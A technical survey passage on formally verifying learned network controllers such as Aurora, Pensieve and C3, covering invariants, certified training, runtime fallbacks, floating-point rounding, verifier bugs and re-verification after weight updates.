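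Their other Aurora proof is doubtful. They report proving with k = 2 that the rate eventually rises in excellent conditions, the requirement that Eliyahu and colleagues had refuted. The two results cannot both be true of the same network, because a run in which Aurora slows down forever contains two consecutive states that are not good, and the k-induction query would have found them. The proof may instead concern the weaker requirement that the rate eventually changes. The paper describes its two Aurora proofs as settling properties that the earlier tool could not verify, and slides from a talk by Amir and colleagues list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" separately. However, the formula in the paper's appendix is for an increase. Alternatively, they may have used a different trained network. An operator should rerun this query before relying on the result.

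The proof for Pensieve covers only a narrow case of the requirement that it reduce the bit rate when downloads are slow and the buffer is nearly empty. The proof, with k = 1, took about 20 minutes. According to the appendix, it assumes that the buffer holds exactly four seconds of video, the previous chunk had the second-lowest bit rate, and all eight past downloads took equally long, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The formula requires only that Pensieve does not choose the highest bit rate, so even a choice of 2850 kbps would satisfy it. Eight equal download times are rare on a real link, although Amir and colleagues call their assumptions realistic.

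For DeepRM, they removed the assumption about how busy the cluster is, letting the inputs that describe it take any value. They proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM prefers scheduling the second job to waiting. It therefore never waits in this situation, even when the cluster is full. This means that the earlier counterexamples, which looked like isolated failures, reflect how DeepRM always behaves in this situation. The proof also helps clarify a passage in which Eliyahu and colleagues name one requirement as proved (with five small jobs and a half-used cluster, schedule one) but describe another (with one large job and an idle cluster, schedule it). If both studies used the same network, the requirement about five small jobs holds, and the other remains open.

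### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves. If no bad state satisfies it, the system can never reach a bad state. Checking an invariant requires only one copy of the neural network, because the query concerns a single step.

Suppose the toy controller runs on a slower link, where throughput never exceeds 0.6. A chunk at the low bit rate never drains the buffer, and a chunk at the high bit rate drains it by at most 0.1. The engineer wants to prove that the buffer never runs dry. The condition "the buffer level is at least 0.2" is an invariant if the run starts there:

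- From a buffer level between 0.2 and 0.3, the controller always picks the low bit rate at these throughputs, so the level does not fall.
- From a level above 0.3, it may pick the high bit rate, but the level then falls by at most 0.1 and stays above 0.2.

The proof covers a video of any length. Bounded model checking would need one more copy of the network for every further chunk.

The hard part is finding the invariant, because no algorithm can do this for every system. In whiRL 2.0, the user therefore chooses which inputs or outputs to vary, and the tool runs a binary search for the point where a query changes from violated to proved, much like the search for ε*. For Aurora, this gives a limit on how far the rate can fall in one step under excellent conditions. Another search gives the loss level above which Aurora always slows down. Both results describe single decisions, but they hold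 at every state with the given kind of history, and therefore throughout any run.

Amir and colleagues also applied the second search to several copies of Aurora that they had trained on the same data to about the same reward, and found that the copies failed under different conditions. Some failed to slow down only when loss varied enough within the history that the largest measurement was at least twice the smallest. In others, failures to slow down depended on the absolute level of loss.

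### Modelling the network

All these proofs depend on the transition relation, and whiRL's relations model very little of the network. For Aurora, each step adds a new measurement to the history, but the model has no link capacity or queue, so nothing connects loss or delay to how fast Aurora sends. The proofs therefore hold for every network that produces measurements in the stated range. The model can express the requirement "if loss stays heavy, Aurora slows down", but it can't express "Aurora uses at least half of the link" because it doesn't include the link's capacity.

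For Pensieve, the relation that Eliyahu and colleagues list shifts the histories, reduces the chunk count by one and records the chosen bit rate, but it does not update the buffer. In a real player, a buffer of 12 seconds grows to 13 if the next four-second chunk takes 3 seconds to arrive, but the listed relation would also permit a buffer of 5 seconds. Some of the reported videos may therefore be impossible, and an engineer could check them by recomputing the buffer from the download times.

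Arun, Arashloo and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior*, put most of their effort into the network. Their tool, CCAC, verifies congestion controllers that people wrote by hand as rules, and uses a model of the whole path between sender and receiver. The path has a fixed link rate C, a propagation delay, a buffer of limited size and a maximum jitter D. Within these limits, the solver can delay data however it likes. If the sender always has data waiting, the amount S(t) that the path has delivered by time t satisfies

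C(t − D) ≤ S(t) ≤ Ct

A path with a 12 Mbps link and 40 milliseconds of jitter delivers between 11.52 and 12 megabits in the first second. This rule covers many real effects, such as Wi-Fi equipment releasing packets in bursts. Two such paths in series, with unlimited buffers, behave like one path with the lower of the two rates and the sum of the two jitters.

Arun and colleagues do not let the link rate vary freely, because the solver could then produce the behavior of any network, including one that delivers almost nothing, and no controller could satisfy any useful requirement. For the same reason, they exclude paths where a bursty device feeds a buffer too small for its bursts, since such a path drops packets whatever the sender does. These paths exist on the Internet, so the proofs do not apply to every real network.

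In return, CCAC can prove statements about performance. For Copa, a controller that reacts to delay, it proved that one jittery element on the path can reduce link use to 50 per cent but no lower. It also found a case where several jittery elements in a row reduce throughput almost to zero. For BBR, another hand-written controller, it found network behaviour that stops the controller from detecting free capacity. Arun and colleagues worked out a fix, and Facebook independently adopted the same one.

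CCAC also works over a limited number of steps, with only one to three per round trip to keep the queries small. The discrete model allows everything that the continuous one does, so proofs about it also hold for the continuous one, though a counterexample may need checking by hand. For longer runs, the user proves with CCAC that the controller moves towards the right rate within a certain time on a fixed link, then extends the proof by hand using induction. The model covers a single sender, so it cannot be used to check whether two senders share a link fairly.

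Placing a learned controller in CCAC's path model would combine the strengths of both tools. The path constraints are linear with some true-or-false choices, the same form that solvers use for ReLU networks. But Aurora's inputs are ratios of two variables, such as packets sent divided by packets received, which are not linear. An engineer would have to approximate these ratios, as with throughput and download time in Pensieve, and add a copy of the neural network for every decision.

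### Closed-loop work in 2026

*Closed-loop* verification covers the controller and the network together, as each responds to the other. The diffRL results on Aurora compare decisions at two related inputs, so they are not closed-loop. Canopy, which *CCLab* (2026) describes as bringing formal verification into the learning loop, belongs with methods that change the training.

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) argues that verifying the throughput of Sage, a learned congestion controller, is infeasible in practice. A proof would have to model Sage's neural network together with the Linux kernel's packet timing, the queues and a changing link, over hundreds of round trips. The argument is convincing for the exact behaviour of a deployed system, but it does not rule out proofs in a simpler model such as CCAC's, which replaces many of these details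 with one limit on jitter. Such proofs would still need many copies of the neural network to cover a sequence of decisions, which would remain a problem.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) likewise lists long runs among the main open problems, along with controllers that have internal memory and systems where several controllers act at once. The last problem matters on the Internet, where other senders on a link may also be learning.

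In robotics and power systems, engineers can avoid long chains of copies by using Lyapunov or barrier functions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to verify both with α,β-CROWN. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system settles, and a barrier function marks a boundary that no step crosses, much like an invariant. With either function, checking a single step is enough to prove a claim about endless runs. Both methods need equations for how the system changes over time, which engineers have for an aircraft or a generator but not for network traffic from unknown users.

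Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, apply the one-step idea to queues without verifying the neural network at all. A separate program checks each action before the network carries it out, and corrects it if necessary. To keep a queue below a cap Q, the program requires that

packets removed ≥ current queue + most packets that could arrive − Q

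If a queue capped at 100 packets holds 70 and at most 50 more can arrive during a step, the action must remove at least 20. The queue then starts the next step with at most 100 packets, and by induction it stays within the cap as long as the program can certify every action. Real schedulers may serve fewer packets than the program requests. If a scheduler serves at least 80 per cent of each request, the program requests 25 packets to guarantee that 20 are removed. When measurements arrive late, the program uses an upper bound on the queue length instead of the last reading.

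This guarantee holds for any controller, regardless of size, because it depends only on the action. It assumes that traffic stays within the declared maximum and that the scheduler delivers its minimum share. Bilal and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation and leave Linux and hardware tests to future work. Because discarded packets count as removed, the program can certify an action that keeps the queue short by discarding traffic, unless the operator limits discards. If the operator does limit them, a surge may leave no action that satisfies every constraint, and the program then runs a fallback action without a hard guarantee.

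## Training for verified properties and falling back when they fail

When a verifier finds a violation, an engineer can retrain the controller, choose a different one or put a safeguard around it. More training of the same kind may not help. In Eliyahu and colleagues' study, the requirements that Aurora failed were ones it had failed since the first training episode, and Zangooei and colleagues saw some certified pairs of actions become unsafe as training continued. The usual reward measures average performance, so it does little to improve a controller's behavior on rare inputs.

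### Adding the certificate to the reward

Canopy is a training method for congestion controllers that adds the verifier's result to the reward. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests its first version. *Canopy* keeps the central idea of measuring how close a controller comes to satisfying a property, instead of recording only a pass or a fail.

C3 starts from Orca, a controller with two levels. A hand-written algorithm, TCP Cubic, sets the congestion window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit without acknowledgement. At longer intervals, a neural network reads the queueing delay and five other measurements and outputs a number a between −1 and 1, which rescales the window:

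window = 2²ᵃ × Cubic's window

The network can therefore cut Cubic's window to a quarter or multiply it by four. Yang and colleagues found two ways this can go wrong. With random noise of up to 5 per cent in the delay reading, Orca kept its window small on a link with almost no queue. On another link, without added noise, Cubic's windows were above 100, but Orca kept cutting them to below 50.

They set three requirements:

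- **Low delay:** if all recent queueing delays are in the lowest quarter of their scale, the window must not shrink.
- **High delay:** if they are all in the highest quarter, the window must not grow.
- **Robustness:** an error of up to 5 per cent in the delay must not change the window by more than 1 per cent.

The low-delay requirement would rule out the fault that Eliyahu and colleagues found in Aurora, which kept slowing down on a perfect link. Yang and colleagues trained one controller for both delay requirements and another for robustness, so neither had to learn all three requirements.

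At each training step, C3 splits the range of delays into five parts and leaves the other inputs at their measured values. For each part, interval bounds give a lowest and a highest value of a, and therefore of the window. Suppose delays are low, the previous window was 95 and Cubic now suggests 100. If a lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the new window lies between 93.3 and 107.2, and the change lies between −1.7 and 12.2. The window might shrink, so this part gets no certificate. Instead it gets a score, which is the share of the output range that the requirement permits:

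12.2 / (12.2 + 1.7) ≈ 0.88

A score of 1 certifies that the controller meets the requirement, and a score of 0 means that its whole output range breaks it. An untrained controller would fail a yes-or-no test almost every time, so the test would give little indication of which changes helped. The score gives more guidance, but only once the range overlaps the permitted outputs. A range from −50 to −40 and one from −2 to −1 both score 0, although the second is much closer to passing. The score also measures outputs rather than delays, and loose bounds may include outputs that the controller never produces, so a score of 0.88 does not mean that 88 per cent of the delays are safe.

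C3 then trains on a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × certificate score

The ordinary reward rises with throughput and falls with loss and delay. In the main experiments λ is 0.25, so a gain of 0.1 in the ordinary reward outweighs any loss of less than 0.3 in the score. Yang and colleagues first set out to find the best controller among those that provably satisfy the property. The weighted sum they used instead is easier to optimize, but it lets training sacrifice some satisfaction of the property for performance. They acknowledge that C3 may not produce a controller that satisfies the property on all inputs.

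### What C3 gained and what it cost

Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 18 synthetic links with sudden changes in capacity and four recorded ones, including mobile networks. At every decision, they split the delay range into 50 parts and tried to certify each. The table gives the share of decisions at which all 50 parts had a certificate:

| Requirement | C3 | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
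| High delay | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
| Low delay | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| Robustness | 44–70% | Orca stayed below 5% |

Each certificate covers one decision, with every input except delay fixed at its recorded value, so the percentages describe these 22 links and not the whole input space. The parts also have to cover every combination of recent delays. If each part kept all the readings within the same slice of the range, the parts together would miss any history in which the delay moved from one slice to another. An engineer who reuses the method should check how the code makes the split.

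The comparison with Orca probably overstates how differently the two controllers behave. C3 rewards networks that interval bounds can certify, so it makes them easier to verify as well as safer. Orca may satisfy a requirement at many decisions where these loose bounds fail to prove it. Running a stronger verifier such as α,β-CROWN on both controllers would show how much of the gap comes from their behaviour rather than from the loose bounds.

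The performance results do not depend on the bounds. Yang and colleagues compared the controller trained for the delay requirements with Orca and three hand-written algorithms, Cubic, Vegas and BBR. On links with small buffers, its 95th-percentile delay was 7 to 38 per cent lower than Orca's, and it used slightly more of the capacity. With buffers five times as large, its delay was 29 to 78 per cent lower, but it used 7.5 per cent less of the capacity on highly variable links. The low-delay requirement applies only once the queue has almost drained, so the controller can be slow to speed up again.

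C3's 95th-percentile delays were 13 to 84 per cent lower than Cubic's, and it used 2 to 7 per cent more of the link than Vegas. BBR used more of the link than C3 in most settings but had longer delays. Noise of 5 per cent in the delay reading reduced link use by at most 2 per cent for the controller trained for robustness, compared with up to 18 per cent for Orca.

A larger λ puts more weight on low delay. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delay by another 42 per cent and link use by 10.1 per cent. C3 slowed training from 29.6 epochs per second to 6.2 because it bounds the network ten times per step, once for each of the five parts under each delay requirement. With one part instead of five, training ran at 17.7 epochs per second, but the looser bounds gave poorer guidance and the resulting controller's 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high.

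Yang and colleagues also tracked the certificate score while they trained Orca in the ordinary way. As the reward rose, the certificate score fell, so training was moving the controller away from the requirement.

### Training until the proof succeeds

Ouroboros keeps training a neural network until a verifier certifies it. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) applies it to five components of computer systems, none of which is a network controller.

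One of these is a database index, which uses a record's key to predict where the record is stored. Suppose the keys 100 and 200 are at positions 40 and 41, and predictions may be off by at most 5. For every key between them, including keys not in the database, the output must be between 35 and 46. If the network outputs 60 for key 150, the verifier returns 150 as a counterexample. Ouroboros adds that key to the training data with a correct position, retrains the network and repeats the check.

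The simple version of this loop learns slowly because each failed check adds only one example. Ouroboros collects several counterexamples from different parts of the input space and generates more training data around them. It also tests each new network on the old counterexamples and skips the slow verification step if the network still fails. On average, these changes made the loop 2.8 times faster.

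Wei and colleagues compared four of the verified networks with ordinary ones:

| Network | Ordinary training | Ouroboros | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory manager | 5 s | 25 s | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| Database query-size estimator | 19 s | 43 s | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Storage delay predictor | 3 s | 47 s | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Bloom filter | 1 s | 474 s | 99.9% | 99.5% |

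Training these small networks to satisfy verified properties barely reduced their accuracy. For the Bloom filter, which tests whether an item belongs to a set, the ordinary network had a false-positive rate of 56.2 per cent despite scoring 99.9 per cent on the test data. The verified network had a false-positive rate of 2.2 per cent.

The query-size estimator and the delay predictor must satisfy monotonicity properties. Ouroboros proves these by bounding the slope of the output over a box of inputs, and splits the box if the slope could have either sign. This method needs only one copy of the network, while diffRL needs two. But it suits networks that output one number, not those that pick the highest of six scores, as Pensieve does.

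Ouroboros would also be difficult to apply to a controller like Pensieve because reinforcement learning provides no correct actions with which to label the counterexamples. When a label is missing, Ouroboros can penalize the size of the violation, so an output of 20 where the limit is 10 adds a penalty of 10. However, Yang and colleagues point out that Ouroboros's method for choosing where to search for counterexamples applies only to supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers.

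Wei and colleagues also compared added data with a penalty based on the verifier's bounds, which is closer to C3's approach. For a larger database index, added data produced a verified network in four hours, while the penalty had not produced one after 24 hours. They tested only one task and their own version of the penalty, and they attribute part of their success with added data to the small number of inputs. This result is still a reason to doubt that a certificate score alone will lead to a complete proof.

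### Retraining on adversarial network conditions

In *Robustifying Network Protocols with Adversarial Examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) train a second learner, the adversary, to produce network conditions in which a controller performs badly even though a better result was possible. If a better result didn't have to be possible, the adversary could cut the link's capacity to almost nothing, which would teach the controller very little. The engineer then adds the conditions the adversary produces to the controller's training.

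This method works on whole sessions, in which the controller's choices affect what happens next. It needs no formal model of the network and works for controllers that are too large to verify. But the adversary can miss a failure, just as an attack on a single decision can.

The three methods therefore leave an engineer with different guarantees:

| Method | Guarantee at the end of training |
|---|---|
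| C3 | None over all inputs, though its verifier can certify individual decisions |
| Ouroboros | If the loop finishes, the property holds for every input in the stated range, or for a stated share of that range |
| Adversarial retraining | None |

The condition on Ouroboros matters because the loop may never finish, for example when the network is too small to fit both the data and the property. The "stated share" applies to properties such as the Bloom filter's. Ouroboros computes that share by treating all inputs as equally likely by default.

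An engineer can also run a complete verifier on a finished controller trained with C3 or adversarial retraining. If the verifier returns a certificate, it holds however the controller was trained. The role of the two training methods is then to make the controller more likely to pass.

### Choosing among trained controllers

Training the same design several times from different random starting points produces controllers that earn similar rewards but behave differently. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) uses a verifier to choose among them. This relies on the assumption that good decisions resemble one another while bad ones differ, so controllers that agree on unfamiliar inputs are more likely to be right.

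For each pair of controllers, the verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs over a whole range of inputs:

D(N₁, N₂) = max over x in X of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|

The search is a bisection like the one for ε*. Each query tests whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least α. A controller's score is its average D with the others. If A and B differ by at most 0.1, A and C by 0.9, and B and C by 0.8, then A, B and C score 0.5, 0.45 and 0.85, and the method drops C. Amir and colleagues removed the highest-scoring quarter in each round and stopped when the remaining scores were similar or after a set number of rounds.

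They tested this on 16 copies of Aurora that had all earned high rewards in training. During training, each sender started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new conditions, it could start at up to eight times the capacity on a link with a small buffer, which can cause extreme packet loss. Only seven of the 16 copies coped in simulation. The method removed all nine that failed and kept only the best copy. The first four it removed were the four worst, which had a 1 in 1,820 probability of happening by chance.

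When Amir and colleagues estimated the differences with gradient-based searches instead of the verifier, the searches often missed the largest disagreement, and in most cases the method then kept controllers that performed poorly.

Selecting a controller by agreement can miss a fault that all the copies share. Controllers trained with the same reward on the same simulated links may all learn to slow down on a perfect link, and their agreement would then wrongly count in their favor. Selection improves the odds of getting a good controller, but an engineer still has to check the chosen one against the actual requirements. Selection also takes a lot of computation, since 16 controllers form 120 pairs and each pair needs its own search.

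### Handing control to a simple rule

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems*, add a runtime monitor to a learned video controller. The monitor checks for signs of uncertainty, such as unfamiliar inputs, and switches to a simple rule when it finds them. Engineers do not need to list the bad situations in advance. However, the monitor does not prove any properties of the controller, and it can miss a familiar-looking input that leads to a bad decision.

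A fallback can also bring back the fault it was meant to prevent. Suppose an engineer tries to reduce stalls by making the toy controller pick the low bit rate whenever the buffer level is below 0.3. At a throughput of 1 and a buffer level of 0.32, the network alone picks the high bit rate with a margin of 0.44, and changing that decision takes an attack power of 0.147. With the rule in place, a power just above 0.02, about a seventh as much, is enough, because the attacker only has to push the buffer reading below 0.3.

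The solution is to verify the network and the rule together. A threshold on one input adds a single binary variable to the MILP, and the combined query would reveal the low attack power. The engineer could then use two thresholds, switching to the low bit rate below 0.3 and back only above 0.4. This stops noise from repeatedly flipping the decision, but the controller's choice now depends on its earlier choices, so the proof has to cover sequences of decisions. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs must also be verified with the network, because an attacker may be able to force the fallback by making ordinary inputs look unfamiliar.

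Wei and colleagues raise three objections to override rules. The first is that a rule for correcting single outputs cannot express some requirements, such as that no job waits forever. An engineer can sometimes solve this by adding a counter, for example so that the scheduler must run any job that has waited 100 rounds. But several jobs may reach the limit together, so the engineer has to prove that the scheduler can always obey the rule. Bilal and colleagues' queue-checking program has a similar difficulty during traffic surges.

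Their second objection is that rules slow the system down. This matters for a database index that answers millions of requests per second, but hardly for Pensieve, which makes one decision per chunk. Their third objection is that engineers have to keep the rules consistent with the network, so they have to check the combination again after every retraining.

The simple rule also has to perform well enough to take over. On the link where Orca kept cutting its window below 50, handing control back to Cubic would have helped. But on links with large buffers, C3's 95th-percentile delay was 57 to 84 per cent lower than Cubic's, so a monitor that switches to Cubic too often would bring back the long queues the learned controller was meant to avoid.

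## What a certificate covers once the controller is deployed

A certificate applies to the mathematical function that the solver received. The deployed software may differ from that function because it chooses actions by a different rule, rounds its sums or loads newer weights. Even if the software matches the function exactly, the certified decision may be a poor one.

### Stable decisions and correct decisions

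A controller that always picks 300 kbps passes every robustness query and, as Zangooei and colleagues note, every monotonicity check. An engineer can add requirements that it would fail, such as Kazak and colleagues' rule for when the buffer is well filled and downloads are fast. The engineer can also use the diffRL formula to compare a controller with a trusted baseline and search for inputs where the two choose very different actions. The baseline could be "pick the highest bit rate below the last measured throughput", which adds only a few binary variables. A controller stuck at 300 kbps would fail this comparison on any fast link.

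A robustness query can also fail a good controller, if the best bit rate changes somewhere inside the perturbation set.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often counterexamples for image classifiers are false positives. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three networks that read handwritten digits and three that classify small colour photographs. A counterexample counted as a false positive if the network's new label reasonably described the altered image, such as "6" for a zero that now looked like a six. To judge this at scale, they used a panel of other classifiers and accepted any label that about 30 per cent of the panel chose.

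The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9 per cent for digits and 1.95 per cent for photographs, but these match only the first network in each group, at one perturbation size. Across all the networks, its counts add up to 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7 per cent) and 75 among 2,231 for photographs (3.4 per cent). Afzal and colleagues checked the first networks' counterexamples by eye and found that the panel had missed many false positives. With their corrections, the totals for those networks are 79 of 695 for digits (11.4 per cent, although the paper prints 12.86) and 35 of 615 for photographs (5.7 per cent).

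They then changed the property to allow any label that the panel accepted for the original image. The number of certificates for the digit networks rose from 1,572 to 1,682, and the false-positive rate for the first network fell to 3.2 per cent.

An engineer could give Pensieve a set of acceptable bit rates in the same way. No labelled data exist, but the engineer can use the reward to choose the set. Suppose the last chunk was at 1850 kbps and the buffer is full enough to prevent a stall. Under the simplest version of the reward, another chunk at 1850 kbps earns 1.85. A chunk at 2850 kbps earns 2.85 minus a switching penalty of 1, which is also 1.85, while one at 1200 kbps earns only 0.55. Which of the first two is better depends on later chunks, so an engineer could reasonably accept both. Four queries then check whether any of the other four bit rates can score higher than both accepted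 ones.

Which bit rates are acceptable depends on what the perturbation represents. The acceptable rates stay the same if an attacker only falsifies the readings, but they change if the link itself slows down, as the correct classification did in the power-grid study.

### Controllers that sample their actions

Earlier studies had found, on a limited set of traces, that Pensieve rarely picked certain bit rates even when conditions seemed ideal for them. Dethise and colleagues tested this for 1200 kbps. They began with the conditions that should favour it most: a constant measured throughput of 1200 kbps, a previous chunk at the same bit rate, and a buffer that was neither very full nor very empty. The solver proved that 1200 kbps never had the highest score under these conditions. They then removed as many conditions as they could, and the proof still held when only the four most recent throughput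 measurements were fixed at 1200 kbps and the other 21 inputs could take any value.

A Pensieve that samples its actions can still pick 1200 kbps. If gⱼ is the score of bit rate j minus the score of 1200 kbps, the probability of picking 1200 kbps is

P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(gⱼ))

where the sum covers the other five bit rates. The proof shows that at least one gⱼ is always positive, so P is below one half. It does not show that P is small. If one rival were slightly ahead and the other four far behind, Pensieve would pick 1200 kbps almost half the time.

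The proof also fixes the four throughput values at 1200 kbps, so it does not cover a measurement of 1204 kbps. An operator would need to repeat the proof with a range, such as 1100 to 1300 kbps.

For a controller that samples, a useful certificate has to bound the probability itself. To guarantee that P never exceeds a limit τ, it is enough that some rival always leads by at least

ln((1 − τ)/τ)

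For a limit of 1 per cent, this lead is about 4.6. The solver searches for an input at which all five leads are below 4.6. These constraints are linear, so one MILP query is enough. If no such input exists, the limit holds. If the solver finds one, the limit may still hold, because several smaller leads can be enough together, such as five leads of 3.0 each. A second query can therefore search for an input at which all five leads are below 3.0. Any such input violates the limit.

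A small probability per decision can add up over a whole video. If Pensieve had a 1 per cent chance of picking a risky bit rate at each of 48 chunks (a little over three minutes of video), it would pick one at least once in about 38 per cent of viewings. To keep the risk for the whole video below 1 per cent, the engineer can divide the per-decision limit by 48, which raises the required lead to 8.5. The certificate then has to cover every state the player can reach.

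Robustness needs a similar change, because sampling can produce different actions even from identical inputs. The engineer can instead bound how much a perturbation changes the action probabilities. If no permitted perturbation changes the difference between any two scores by more than Δ, every probability stays within a factor of exp(Δ) of its original value. With Δ = 0.1, a probability of 20 per cent stays between 18.1 and 22.1 per cent.

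Zangooei and colleagues assume that the controller always takes the highest-scoring action. This is common in deployment, but an operator still has to check the code that turns scores into actions. If the code samples an action instead, the simplest fix is to make it take the highest-scoring one. That changes how the controller behaves, so the operator should measure its average performance again. For example, Pensieve would stop choosing 1200 kbps under the conditions of the proof.

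### Rounding in the solver and in the network

The encoding assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers compute with limited precision and accept values that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance. Dethise and colleagues ran the solver CPLEX with a precision of 10⁻⁸ and consider errors of this size negligible. This is reasonable when the margin is much larger than the tolerance. In the toy controller, the lowest margin is still 0.003, or 300,000 times the tolerance, when ε is 0.001 below ε*.

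The network can magnify small numerical errors in verification. If a binary variable is 10⁻⁸ away from zero and the constant M⁺ is 1000, a unit that should be off can output 0.00001, and later layers may multiply this. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) demonstrates efficient ways to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. An engineer can reduce the risk by requiring the margin to stay above a small positive number, such as 0.001, instead of zero.

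The controller itself also rounds its sums when it runs, and a more precise solver does not help with this. Suppose someone adds 1,000,000 to the sum in each of the toy controller's hidden units and cancels it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the lowest margin at ε = 0.12 is still 0.04, so the certificate holds. But the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use can represent values near a million only in steps of 1/16. At the worst permitted input, the hidden values of 0.34 and 0.10 become 0.3125 and 0.125. The margin is then

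0.3125 − 0.125 − 0.2 = −0.0125

and the controller picks the low bit rate at an input where the certificate guarantees the high one.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, made this change to a digit classifier. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the running network classified differently, so those certificates were false. The same change to a colour-photograph classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent of the total.

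For networks without such tampering, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none for test images at the distances researchers normally use. Ordinary rounding is therefore unlikely to affect the Pensieve results, although nobody appears to have checked. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at distances of up to 0.009, so an operator who compresses a controller to run on phones has more reason to check.

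Murray's remedy is to make the certifier allow for rounding error. The ordinary check requires the margin at an input to exceed L·ε, where L limits how fast the margin can change. The new check adds to this threshold a bound on the rounding error that holds for every input within distance ε. It takes milliseconds per input and rules out few certificates on most of the models, though more on the colour-photograph classifier.

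The order of the additions matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Subtracting first gives the correct answer of 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes how an attacker can build such a sum into a hidden unit and use it to switch on a backdoor. One altered digit classifier was 98.11 per cent accurate when PyTorch ran it on a GPU in batches of ten images, but only 0.11 per cent accurate when it ran one image at a time.

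The researchers tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and a version of β-CROWN, on four such networks. Every verifier missed at least two of the backdoors, one that depended on the precision of the numbers and another on a rare order of additions. The second backdoor never switched on in the eight hardware and software settings they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still find it because operators rarely know every order their system might use.

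These attacks require control over the weights, so they are a serious concern for an operator who downloads a trained controller from a stranger, but much less so for one who trains it in-house. Either operator can fix the precision, rounding and order of operations in the deployed software and use a verifier that follows the same steps. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error.

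A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 such queries. ESBMC, in its basic setting, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. All 121 were false alarms, which do less harm than false certificates. However, these tools are not yet a practical replacement for neural network verifiers.

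### Errors in the verifier

A verifier can also contain programming errors, which are hard to notice when it certifies a property that no other tool can settle. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with a total of 206 hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that certifies any property these counterexamples violate has made an error. Half of the training was meant to make the network misclassify the chosen points, and the other half to make it classify correctly wherever an attack was likely to search. In the two networks they examined closely, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

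Three well-known verification tools have issued false certificates. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small block of values by its mean. Both tools use a software library that computed bounds as if neighbouring blocks never overlapped, so it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed this. A 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified all ten properties of one network with smooth activations and 19 of 20 properties of two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

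No tool issued a false certificate for the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional networks without pooling, the kinds closest to Pensieve. This is reassuring but does not rule out other errors. Running two verifiers gives an operator some protection, provided they do not share the faulty code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for example, would both have issued the same false certificates. Marabou's recorded proofs give stronger protection, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

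The competition includes tests with known answers. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every query in the version of SoundnessBench used in 2025 has a counterexample. The 2026 edition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. An engineer can run a simpler test on any controller by widening the perturbation set until it includes a known counterexample and confirming that the verifier doesn't issue a certificate.

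Counterexamples need checking as well. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the query's limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a decision is stable for every throughput down to 3 Mbps but changes just below that. One tool could correctly prove the decision stable over that range while another earned points for a counterexample slightly under 3 Mbps.

In 2026, the organizers required every input to satisfy its limits exactly. They ran it through one fixed version of the network software and sorted the results as follows:

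| Network's output | Verdict | Effect on a tool that certified the property |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | Correct | Penalty for a wrong answer |
| Violates it only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ | Correct with tolerance, full points | None |
| Does not violate it even with the tolerance | Incorrect | None |

The second row covers inputs so close to the boundary that rounding determines the outcome. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so a borderline counterexample could still get a different verdict on another system. Choosing a reference is easier for an operator, who should use the software that will run the controller.

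### New weights

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and even a small update can invalidate it. If retraining the toy controller reduces the first hidden unit's weight on throughput from 2 to 1.9, the controller still picks the high bit rate at the measured input, with a margin of 0.34 instead of 0.4. But at the worst input allowed by ε = 0.12, the margin falls from 0.04 to −0.008, so the certificate does not hold for the new weights.

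The same applies to any step that changes the function, such as removing small weights, storing them with fewer bits, or rescaling the inputs. A controller that keeps learning while it runs loses its certificate at every update.

Repeating the proof is usually easy because the property stays the same. Dethise and colleagues read the weights from a file, so an engineer can verify a new version with the same structure by replacing that file. Each of their searches for ε* finished within ten minutes, fast enough to run before every release.

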